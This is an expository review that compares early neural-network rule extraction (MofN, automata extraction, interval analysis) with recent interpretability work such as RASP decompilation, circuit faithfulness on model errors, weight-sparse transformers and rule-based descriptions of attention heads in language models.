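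MIPS also failed on balanced parentheses and on keeping a running total modulo 4, which needs only four states. Giles's group had recovered a ten-state automaton in 1991. This doesn't prove the older method would have worked here, because MIPS may have found the right states but no formula for them. But someone who had read the older papers would probably have thought to report the automaton when the formula search failed.

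Michaud and colleagues mention Tracr as a project that does the opposite of theirs. They don't cite Giles, Omlin or Weiss.

Transformers are harder to turn back into programs, so some researchers made the problem easier by choosing networks that were certain to correspond to one. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) and a related project co-written by David Krueger tried to recover the RASP programs that Tracr had compiled into transformers. Others trained modified transformers whose weights always correspond to a program.

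In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small, normally trained transformers into programs. They first rewrote the whole network in D-RASP, a version of RASP with the same kind of attention as a real transformer. The translation is exact if layer normalisation is linear and approximate if it is only nearly linear. Either way, the program is useless to a reader because it needs a separate variable for every path through the network. A model with four layers of four attention heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

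In the second stage, Huang and colleagues simplify the program by using a technique from circuit discovery to remove whatever has little causal effect on the output. Where they can, they also replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "select equal symbols". They judge whether a decompilation is successful by what was called a fidelity threshold in the older vocabulary. The short program must give the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs.

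The program shrank from 16 million lines to three. The network had been trained to find the most common symbol in a string. The program looks at all positions equally, works out how often each symbol occurs, and outputs the most frequent one. A one-layer network trained on the same task gave an equivalent three-line program. For copying a string with no repeated symbols, the method produced a program that finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. This is the pattern-continuing circuit that researchers had already found by hand in language models.

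One of the extracted programs shows how a transformer can recognise a regular language, balanced brackets nested at most four deep, without acting like an automaton. An automaton would use one state for each depth and move between these states as it reads. The transformer's program instead compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows a closing bracket if there have been more opening than closing ones, another opening bracket if the difference is less than four, and the end of the string if the totals are equal.

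Decompilation worked only on networks that had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They could decompile the networks for all eight algorithmic tasks where performance held up on the longer strings, but for none of the three where it didn't. For formal languages, decompilation worked on 9 of the 14 that networks had learned in general form and on none of the other three.

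That fits a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program can do the task in a restricted version of RASP, which the paper introduced. Huang and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the networks had learned something too messy for a short program. But they also admit that the method can miss a short program that exists, for instance when layer normalisation isn't close to linear.

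They haven't tried the method on language models. They think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, though parts of one might correspond to small programs. Separate attempts to write rules for features in language models start from sparse autoencoders instead of RASP.

### How much this branch passed on

The citations support a chain from Omlin and Giles to Tracr, but only one link at a time:

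| Work | Starts from | Produces | Cites work on extracting automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues on L* | Recurrent network | Automaton | Yes, and uses its methods |
| Weiss and colleagues on RASP | Program | Layout of a transformer | Yes, as inspiration |
| Lindner and colleagues | Program | Transformer weights | No |
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent network | Python program | No |
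| Huang and colleagues | Transformer | RASP-like program | No |

The obvious objection is that neither Tracr nor RASP took a method for extracting rules from a network. Tracr took a language from RASP, and RASP took a way of thinking from automata theory. Even that way of thinking may not have come from rule extraction. A 1989 paper by Cleeremans and colleagues already contained the idea that a recurrent network behaves like an automaton, and Giles's group says it was extending that paper. Weiss and colleagues also cite it, and they might have designed RASP even if nobody had ever extracted an automaton, although that seems less likely given that they had spent years doing so.

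The method itself did not carry over to transformers. Both the 1992 search and the rough automaton that Weiss and colleagues built rely on a single hidden state that the network updates after each symbol, and a transformer has no such state. A symbolic model of computation was about the only thing that could carry over. No one extracted RASP-like programs from ordinarily trained transformers until 2026, when Huang and colleagues did so using the target language from this branch and pruning from circuit discovery.

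MIPS is harder to credit to the older work. It resembles the 1992 method more closely than anything else in mechanistic interpretability does, but its only visible link to this branch is a sentence about Tracr. Michaud and colleagues may have picked up the idea second-hand, but grouping hidden states is also an obvious thing to try on a recurrent network that has learned a simple algorithm. Barez and colleagues write that research on circuits in language models "resonates" with automata extraction, which claims only a resemblance.

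The branch is also small. Its programs cover sorting, counting and matching brackets, and most of its networks are much smaller than even GPT-2. Weiss and colleagues said from the start not to expect a strong language model written in RASP. Still, interpretability researchers can rarely check their answers, so they could gain a lot from even a few models that let them do so. RASP was not an arbitrary choice for this purpose, since Lindner and colleagues considered other formal models of transformers and called the best alternative purely theoretical.

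This route can explain some missing citations, since a researcher who tests a tool on Tracr models has no particular reason to cite Omlin and Giles. But it can't explain the missing citations to MofN, validity interval analysis and TREPAN, because none of its links leads back to those methods, which were designed for the kind of feedforward networks that the Circuits researchers began with.

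## Which early findings were made again

If safety researchers lost something by ignoring rule extraction, the old papers should contain findings that they later had to make for themselves. Five ideas from the early 1990s have close counterparts in recent work. The later papers mostly don't cite the earlier ones, but there are several possible reasons for that:

- The finding was lost. It had dropped out of use, and later researchers would have worked differently if they had known it.
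- Later researchers found it independently, and the older version would have saved them little.
- A third field passed it on to both groups, so the newer one had no need of the rule-extraction papers.

### Explanations that miss the network's mistakes

Towell and Shavlik reported fidelity separately for examples the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. On splice junctions, MofN's rules gave the same answer as the network on 95% of the training examples it classified correctly, but only 31% of those it got wrong. For promoters, the figures were 98% and 10%.

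These percentages may be based on very few mistakes. The 93% overall agreement on splice junctions is possible only if the networks got about 2–5% of their training examples wrong, or roughly 15 to 40 of the 900 or so sequences each network trained on. For promoters, the overall figure (99%) is higher than both of the two figures it combines. An ordinary average can't exceed both, so the cause must be rounding or a different way of averaging, and the networks probably made hardly any mistakes.

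Promoter recognition has only two possible answers, so when the rules disagree with a mistaken network, they are right. Agreement of 10% on the network's mistakes therefore means that the rules corrected nine out of ten of them. Towell and Shavlik thought such differences usually came from the low-weight links that the rules leave out, which have little effect individually but together can change whether a unit activates. They called these differences errors and considered minimising them one of the main problems in rule extraction.

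In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in circuits and made it their main subject. In their main test, GPT-2 small had to choose between two names to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. The model chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

For this task, Zhang and colleagues compared circuits found by three programs with one that researchers had found by hand in 2022. They replaced every activation outside each circuit with its average, a technique called mean ablation.

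| Explanation | Task | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET rules | Splice junctions | 87% | 38% |
| MofN rules | Splice junctions | 95% | 31% |
| SUBSET rules | Promoters | 90% | 24% |
| MofN rules | Promoters | 98% | 10% |
| Circuit found by hand | Choosing a name | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Circuit from ACDC | Choosing a name | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Circuit from EAP-IG | Choosing a name | 99.1% | 41.7% |
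| Circuit from Edge Pruning | Choosing a name | 98.3% | 11.4% |

High overall agreement can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. The circuit found by hand matches GPT-2 on almost 99% of all prompts because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes. The usual measure of faithfulness can also hide this failure, because it compares how strongly the circuit and the model favour the right name on average. A score of 1 means they favour it equally. The circuit from Edge Pruning scores 1.49, so it favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, but it reproduces only about one in nine of GPT-2's mistakes.

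Zhang and colleagues tested whether the programs miss mistakes because the examples contain so few. Their rarity can't be the whole reason. When the team looked for circuits in a model called Gemma that answers science questions, 38% of the examples were mistakes, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Another possible explanation is that mistakes tend to be close calls, which any small change can reverse. This explained the gap in some cases. One circuit from a Llama model matched 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were equally close calls. On the name task, the gap remained after correcting for close calls. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, one circuit instead matched mistakes slightly more often than right answers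 (69.4% against 65.6%).

Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 combinations of an attention head and a sentence position to the circuit found by hand, and it reproduced many of the GPT-2 mistakes it had missed. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on GPT-2's mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on its right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of similar structure never raised agreement on the mistakes above 41.3%.

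Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given, which shouldn't affect the answer. The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit did not. When the researchers replaced these heads' input about the object with the input they would have received for a snack, the circuit chose the right name in 107 of those cases. As with the light links in the promoter network, the explanation had left out influences that rarely matter but sometimes decide the answer.

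*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* cites nothing on rule extraction. Of the five ideas, this is the best candidate for a lost finding. Splitting the agreement figure requires only sorting the prompts, with no new experiment. Someone who remembered the 1993 table could have done it as soon as the name circuit was published, but it took about four years. The evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues propose still has no such split among its 15 metrics. One of them, sufficiency, divides the circuit's performance by the model's, so a circuit scores higher if it corrects the mistakes it was meant to explain. For example, a circuit that is right 95% of the time scores about 1.06 if the model is right 90% of the time.

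The same question arises for replacement models. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the original's performance a reconstruction recovers, but this measure is also an average. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a replacement can match behaviour while computing it in different steps, so Zhang and colleagues call agreement on mistakes a necessary test but not a sufficient one.

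However, the older field lost this finding as well. Towell and Shavlik mentioned it in one sentence, and two years later Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN paper reported a single fidelity figure for each problem. The field's standard taxonomy also defines fidelity as a single number, so a safety researcher who had read only the main survey wouldn't have learned to split fidelity into separate figures.

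### Ablation and pruning

MofN's elimination step is a form of ablation. It zeroes the input from each group of links in turn, much as ACDC removes connections from a language model one at a time.

The details differ partly because the networks differ. In the promoter network, zero is an ordinary value that means a condition is false. In a language model, a component's activation may never be zero, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average activation or its activation on another prompt. The choice of substitute can change the conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues used activations from other prompts, the name circuit found by hand reproduced 40.6% of GPT-2's mistakes instead of 15.2%, but it matched only 91.2% of the right answers.

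MofN also tests each group separately and then removes all the groups that seem unnecessary at once, which can change a unit's output. Suppose a unit has a bias of 10 and receives 9.6 from one link, 0.8 from a second and 0.5 from a third. The total is 10.9, so the unit is on. It stays on without the second link (10.1) and without the third (10.4), so both seem unnecessary, but removing both leaves 9.6 and switches it off. Towell and Shavlik corrected such errors by retraining the biases. ACDC avoids this problem by testing each removal on what is left of the circuit.

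MofN's test protects rare cases better than ACDC's. It keeps a group that matters on even one training example, while ACDC uses the average change over all its prompts. A connection that matters only on the 1% of prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong hardly affects that average. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half the total weight. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

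ACDC and MofN both drew on network pruning, so ACDC's developers did not necessarily need MofN. Pruning deletes parts of a network to make it smaller or to stop it from learning accidental patterns. Towell and Shavlik called rule extraction "an extreme form of pruning" and cited two pruning papers from the late 1980s, one by Mozer and Smolensky and the other, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by LeCun, Denker and Solla.

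*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) also cites *Optimal Brain Damage*, and places it in a line of pruning research that includes ACDC and several other methods for finding circuits. It cites no work on rule extraction. Ablation is therefore a clear case of an idea that researchers in both rule extraction and mechanistic interpretability took from a third field, pruning research.

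Pruning research also offered ways to save computation. Deleting each part of a network and measuring the effect is slow, so *Optimal Brain Damage* estimated the effects from second derivatives. Edge attribution patching, a faster alternative to ACDC, uses first derivatives. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. It scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass, while ACDC needs a separate run for each connection it tests. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation or when connections interact.

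Pruning doesn't explain everything about modern ablation. Activation patching has no counterpart in MofN and seems to have come from NLP research.

### Networks made to be readable

KBANN made its networks readable mainly by starting them from an expert's rules. Towell and Shavlik also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly throughout training, because Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1989 that it makes networks easier to interpret. They multiplied each weight by 0.99999 after every example. A splice-junction network could be trained on up to 450,000 examples, counting repeats, and by the end a weight that training did not otherwise change would shrink to about 1% of its original size.

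They also planned to alternate ordinary training with rounding the weights to a few shared values, so that the network would stay readable throughout.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code in a similar way. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Towell and Shavlik wanted links with equal weights so that M-of-N rules would fit, while Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to have few links.

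They measured readability by looking for the smallest circuit that performed well enough on each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

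Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, even without any pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Using a circuit to predict a failure gives much stronger evidence than using it to reproduce right answers.

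Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely ever to compete with leading models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a special model is a downside, but that his team accepts it because it makes the circuits "really clean". MofN also needed a specially built network.

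Gao and colleagues have a partial remedy that KBANN lacked. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The results are preliminary and cover only two tasks.

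*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found reason to distrust the circuits, because pruning can produce one for a task the model never learned. Drori reproduced the main results on models trained on short stories, then pruned them for a nonsense task: after a sentence about a man, the next word should be "is", and after one about a woman, "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

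In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori pruned it using only sentences about one man and one woman. In such sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of them. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names after pruning.

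Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits, but says Gao and colleagues' mean ablation might have been more faithful. The criticism also applies to the pruning, not the sparse training. A commenter suggested that a program that can choose which of many nodes to switch off can find combinations whose effects cancel out. The proposed remedy was to switch off random or deliberately awkward subsets of nodes instead.

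Gao and colleagues don't cite KBANN or MofN, and they almost certainly found their approach independently, with help from research on pruning and sparse training. They couldn't have used KBANN itself, because nobody has a set of rules for predicting Python code that could serve as starting weights. But the older work was still relevant, because Towell and Shavlik checked whether units kept their meanings during training and advised flagging any large shifts. Gao and colleagues also tested their descriptions of individual nodes, but only in three circuits. A routine comparison of every node before and after pruning would have revealed the changes Drori found.

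Training can also get around a constraint, as it did in KBANN when it changed a unit to supply a missing concept. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with the softmax linear unit, an activation function meant to make neurons readable. It pushes less active neurons down to low values, but many features remain packed into those neurons, and a later normalisation step can amplify the low values again.

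### Intervals and proofs

Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that a rule holds for every input the rule covers. Researchers who verify neural networks now prove similar statements, for instance that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. The simplest methods start with a range for each input and work forwards through the network to calculate the range of values each unit could take.

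The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the output unit adds them, so the output is always 1. Working forwards through the network gives a range of 0 to 1 for each hidden unit and therefore 0 to 2 for the output, which is too wide to prove even that the output stays below 1.6.

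Thrun's paper contains two ways around this:

- Work backwards as well. If the output were 1.6 or more, each hidden unit would have to be at least 0.6, because neither can exceed 1. Then x would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible, so the output is below 1.6.
- Split the input range. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the hidden units are at most 0.5 and 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit.

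Thrun's alternative search starts from broad conjectures, such as "every input belongs to this class", and splits those it can't prove into smaller cases. Modern verifiers also split a problem when their ranges are too wide. Thrun also suggested combining the method with symbolic learning. A decision-tree program could propose rules from the training data, and the method could then use intervals to try to prove them.

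The close resemblance is weak evidence that verification researchers borrowed from Thrun. Independent discovery is at least as plausible, because calculating with ranges is a standard mathematical technique that predates both, and anyone who wants guaranteed limits on a network's output is likely to try it. The clearest loss from overlooking earlier research was within rule extraction itself, where Wurm missed Thrun's work. It wouldn't have changed Wurm's proof, but it would have shown him what an incomplete method can still achieve.

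Mechanistic interpretability probably lost little here. Thrun's robot-arm network was tiny, and his rules describe ranges of inputs, such as a joint's angle, which have no obvious equivalent for words. Even a successful proof would cover only the network's answers, not the algorithm that produces them. Still, circuit researchers almost always test their explanations on samples of prompts, and Drori's two-person sentences show how much a sample can miss.

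### Tests with human readers

Towell and Shavlik list "human comprehensible" rules among their four main results, but they did not test the rules on other people. They counted the rules and the conditions in each, then read the rules and judged for themselves whether they made sense. They cite studies suggesting that people struggle with rules that have many conditions and that negated conditions make this harder, and they judged their own rules to be well within human limits. Their counts favored MofN because they counted before the final step, which can turn one weighted rule into as many as five simpler ones.

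Gao and colleagues did much the same 32 years later. They counted the connections in each circuit, then spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. They claim "an unprecedented level of human understandability", but also write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability" and that their measure doesn't fully capture it.

Barez and colleagues propose several tests with people. In one, readers predict a model's answers to new inputs with and without an explanation. If they are right 75% of the time with it and 60% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. In others, readers look for the cause of a mistake or suggest how to fix it. Such studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, since an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. Barez and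 colleagues also warn that the field's current habits can reward explanations that are persuasive but wrong. For example, Drori's circuits looked interpretable until someone compared them with the full model.

Neither Towell and Shavlik nor Gao and colleagues had a result about readers, so there was no such finding to lose or rediscover. Both used size as a substitute because it is easy to count, and they probably chose it independently.

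A test of whether an explanation helps readers predict the network's output would also have to include many prompts that the network gets wrong. On the name task, a person who always picked the right name would match GPT-2 on 99.1% of prompts without reading any explanation, so even a perfect explanation could add less than one percentage point.

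## Whether rules can be extracted from language models now

The harm from neglecting rule extraction depends on whether its methods, or updated versions of them, work on language models. MIPS and decompiling into RASP have so far worked only on small networks trained for simple tasks, but in 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to write rules for parts of real language models.

### Rules for attention heads

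In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues wrote rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in each head's input and output, then looked for rules that predict an output feature from the input features.

A head's output at position t is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

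yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ, with aₜᵢ proportional to exp(xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the list of activations at position i, aₜᵢ is the share of attention that position t gives to position i, and the three W's are matrices of trained weights. A sparse autoencoder rewrites xᵢ as a sum of feature directions dⱼ, each multiplied by the feature's activation fⱼ(xᵢ). An output feature with direction u is active when yₜᵀu is large enough. Substituting the input features into yₜᵀu gives

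yₜᵀu ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aₜᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) × (dⱼᵀ W_Vᵀ u),

and the exponent that sets the attention becomes

Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) × (dⱼᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ).

The activations change with every text, but the last bracket in each formula depends only on the trained weights and the feature directions. Friedman and colleagues use these brackets as two scores:

- The value score of an input feature is how much it raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it.
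- The attention score of a pair of features is how strongly one of them, at the current position, draws attention to the other at an earlier position.

The two scores are fixed numbers, like the link weights that MofN needs, but they connect features instead of units.

One output feature in GPT-2's first layer is active on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". The input feature for "If" has a value score of 0.139, and the attention score from "then" to "If" is 0.132. Suppose the input features for "If" and "then" both have an activation of 5 and nothing else affects the attention. The exponent for "If" is 5 × 5 × 0.132 = 3.3, and e^3.3 is about 27. The other six tokens each have an exponent of 0, and e^0 is 1. "If" therefore gets 27/33, or 82%, of the attention and adds 0.82 × 5 × 0.139 ≈ 0.57 to the output feature. Without this extra attention to "If", all seven tokens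 would get an equal share and "If" would add only about 0.10.

This gives the rule "If … then", which says that the output feature is active when the current word is "then" and "If" came earlier. In a skip-gram rule like this one, any number of words can come between the two. Many features need a list of such rules joined by "or". A feature related to cars, for instance, has "vehicle … cruise", "truck … seat" and many others.

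The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features that draw the most attention to it. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs by either the product of the two scores or a gradient-based estimate of each pair's effect. Both rankings adapt ideas from pruning, which also influenced MofN and ACDC.

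They tested the rules on 100 output features from each of the model's 144 heads. The rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and even then the rules described them less well, perhaps because the autoencoders had found poor features there.

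Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient. Random texts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so a rule that is much too broad loses few points. "Active on every 'then'" would probably score well. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a stricter test for English rules of up to 20 words, such as "starts with b". A language model writes a rule for a set of tokens, then has to pick out unseen members of the set using only that rule. The tokens outside the set match those inside it in length and frequency.

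### What turns a feature off

Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, which describe what stops a feature from being active. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" comes after "://", unless "twitter" has also appeared. The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, so it barely lowers the output feature directly, but it also draws attention away from "://". The attention score from "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". With activations of 5 and no other words competing, a single "twitter" would cut the share of attention on "://" from 100% to 39%, and four would cut it to 14%. When Friedman and colleagues added up to four copies of such a distracting word to the start of a text, first-layer output features became weaker with each copy.

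Absence rules seem to be common. Over a quarter of first-layer features have one according to the paper's abstract, but over a third according to its introduction. Across all layers the share is more than half, and it rises with depth. These figures come from a rough check of the scores of each feature's best pair. In actual texts, the distracting word appears in only 5–25% of the cases that match a skip-gram rule.

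This is still the most useful finding for people who interpret sparse autoencoders. Researchers normally label a feature using the texts that activate it, but those texts seldom show what would have turned it off. SUBSET's rules already included such conditions, as in "B, C and not E".

Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules, which depend on how often a word appears. For example, one feature becomes more active when "games" occurs several times.

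Each rule uses a single feature at each position, although several can affect the attention at once. The search also assumes that the feature that attracts attention carries the relevant information. That assumption is wrong for a head that attends to the previous word because of its position and then detects whether it is an adjective. The rules also ignore the feedforward layers. Only first-layer features correspond to particular tokens, so the conditions of a rule in a later layer need rules of their own, and the lists of rules grow as they did in DeepRED.

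Fully describing the attention heads of GPT-2 small alone would take about 29 million rules, with 2,048 output features per head and 100 rules per feature. The model has 124 million weights, so that is about one rule for every four weights, compared with about one for every 330 weights in MofN's description of the promoter network. Some features may need far fewer rules, but the whole list would still be too long for a person to read.

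Some evidence suggests that shorter lists are possible. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculates the same attention score between features from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but finds features shared by several layers. Most pairs hardly interacted, and in one attention head a single pair interacted far more strongly than any other. Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a model further so that its heads make fewer connections, then explaining each connection by the features at both ends. As with KBANN, the explanation applies only to the altered network.

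### Python programs in place of attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write the rules. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 which words an attention head attends to in some example sentences and asked for a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. They then gave the model the function's best and worst predictions and let it revise the function once. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

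A program's score measures how closely its attention pattern matches the attention head's. Each pair of words has two attention values, one from the head and one from the program. The score is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 70% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the program gives 100% to the first word, the score is (0.7 + 0) / (1 + 0.3), or about 54%.

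The average score was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower figures for the first two, 61% and 67%. Each head's score comes from the program in the whole collection that fitted it best, which was almost never the one written for that head. In TinyLlama, the programs written for each head scored only 28% on average. So Claude was not very good at explaining a particular head, but its many programs included some that fitted other heads.

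Hayes and colleagues ran the models with programs in place of some of the heads' attention patterns, starting with the best fits. The program determines which tokens a head attends to, while the model's own weights still determine what information the head moves. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did little harm to performance on six question-answering tests.

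However, deleting those heads did about as little harm on the question-answering tests as replacing them with programs, at least until a third of the heads were gone in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. Many of the best-fitting programs just attend to the first word of the text, and the heads they replace seem to do little that these tests can detect. On perplexity, the programs beat deletion in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level Hayes and colleagues tried, so they capture something, but this falls well short of showing that a third of the heads are now readable code.

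This is the kind of automatic program writing that Casper recommended in 2023. In the 1995 taxonomy, it would be an eclectic method, like Al Iqbal's. Hayes and colleagues cite RASP and MIPS but none of the older work on rule extraction.

### Rules about when a model gets arithmetic right

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich wrote a different kind of rule in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Their method, MechaRule, looks for parts of a model that matter for a task and learns rules about when each of them matters. In the arithmetic experiments, the models had to add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers below 300, which gives about 359,000 problems. MechaRule has four stages:

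1. Learn if-then rules that predict which problems the model gets right. A language model proposes the conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".
2. Use the rules to divide the problems into groups, choose representative problems from each, and use a fast gradient-based estimate to pick out units that might matter.
3. Search for units whose ablation changes whether the answer is right. A unit here is one of the numbers that a feedforward layer adds to the residual stream, and ablation replaces it with its average.
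4. For each unit found, learn a rule that predicts on which problems its ablation changes the outcome.

The search in stage 3 ablates many units at once. If ablating 64 units changes too few answers, MechaRule rules out all 64 after one test. Otherwise, it splits them into two groups of 32, tests both, and repeats the process on any group that has a large enough effect. This way, finding a single influential unit among 64 takes 13 tests instead of 64.

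Sovrano and colleagues compared the search with testing every candidate unit separately. With only 2–4% of the work, the search found 456 of the 596 units (77%) whose ablation turned right answers wrong, including all 89 that changed at least half the answers in one group of problems. But it found only 24 of the 207 units whose ablation turned wrong answers right. Ablating a large group of units often damages the model in other ways, which can hide a unit whose removal would have helped.

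They counted a rule as good if its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual changes on unseen problems, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Problems solved | Units found | Units with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 (84%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 2.0% | 310 | 115 (37%) |

In total, about half of the units (241 of 485) received a good rule. GPT-J's figures mean little because the model could hardly do the task.

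The 84% for Qwen2-7B also needs caution. When Sovrano and colleagues chose and scored the rules on all the available problems, which should be easier, only 41 of the 135 units had a good rule. They don't explain the difference. The number of units also depends on how they ablate them. When they replaced a unit with the closest value it had taken, instead of its average at that position, only 50 units in Qwen2-7B had any learnable rule.

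Every right answer could be made wrong by ablating at least one of the units found. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ablating a single unit can disable almost everything. Ablating one unit in an early layer of Qwen2-7B left 3% of the answers right in one group of problems and none in another. Such a unit may be necessary for arithmetic without being specific to it.

The rules from stage 1 also helped the search less than one might expect. With good rules, Sovrano and colleagues found 399 units across all their main experiments, which included a second task. When they grouped the problems by the model's activations and used no rules, they still found 342. With deliberately mismatched rules, they found 124.

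A MechaRule rule predicts when damage to a unit will change the model's answer. It doesn't describe what the unit computes or how the units work together to add two numbers. The rules also cover very few units, with 12 good rules for Qwen2-1.5B from 43,008 candidates.

### Logic gates from features

The closest modern equivalent of MofN is in Spanioli and David's *GateWatch* (2026). They wanted readable monitors that use little compute to check a language model's activations for signs of unsafe behaviour. Each monitor is a probe whose yes-or-no inputs record whether a sparse autoencoder feature is active on the last token, on any token, or on at least two tokens.

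One of their three methods, Compile, first trains an ordinary probe, which gives each input a weight and compares the total with a threshold. It rounds the weights to whole numbers and passes the resulting inequality to chip-design software, which finds a small set of logic gates that gives exactly the same answers. For the unit in Towell and Shavlik's example, which is on when at least two of A, C and F are true, four gates are enough: "A and (C or F), or else C and F". If the result is too large, Compile replaces gates with simpler ones, choosing the replacements that reduce accuracy the least.

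On 24 tasks with Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, the final rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. They were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a probe that could use all of the roughly 16,000 features in one layer. The rules had an advantage because they could draw on every layer and every token. When Spanioli and David restricted them to the probe's layer and the last token, rules with up to five gates were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than the probe. Compile produced the best rule on 8 tasks, a direct search through logical formulas on 12, and a network of trainable gates on 4.

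These rules could be useful for safety. A thousand monitors could run at once while slowing the model by only 2–3%, and reading their rules revealed cases in which a monitor relied on an accidental pattern in its training data. But the rules describe the monitor rather than the model, since a feature can indicate that a text is dangerous even if the model doesn't use it. Compile also simplifies its rules to keep them accurate rather than faithful to the original probe, as Zhou recommended for people who want a good readable classifier.

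*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead uses logic gates to describe a model's own circuits. It distinguishes AND gates, OR gates and "adders", whose inputs each contribute part of the effect. Ordinary circuit discovery can miss part of an OR gate. Because either component is enough, removing one changes nothing, so an algorithm like ACDC may drop it and keep only the other. The paper proposes testing components both by removing them and by restoring them in a run on a corrupted prompt. Restoring either component of an OR gate brings the behaviour back, so this test finds both. AND gates need the removal test, because removing either component destroys the behaviour but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

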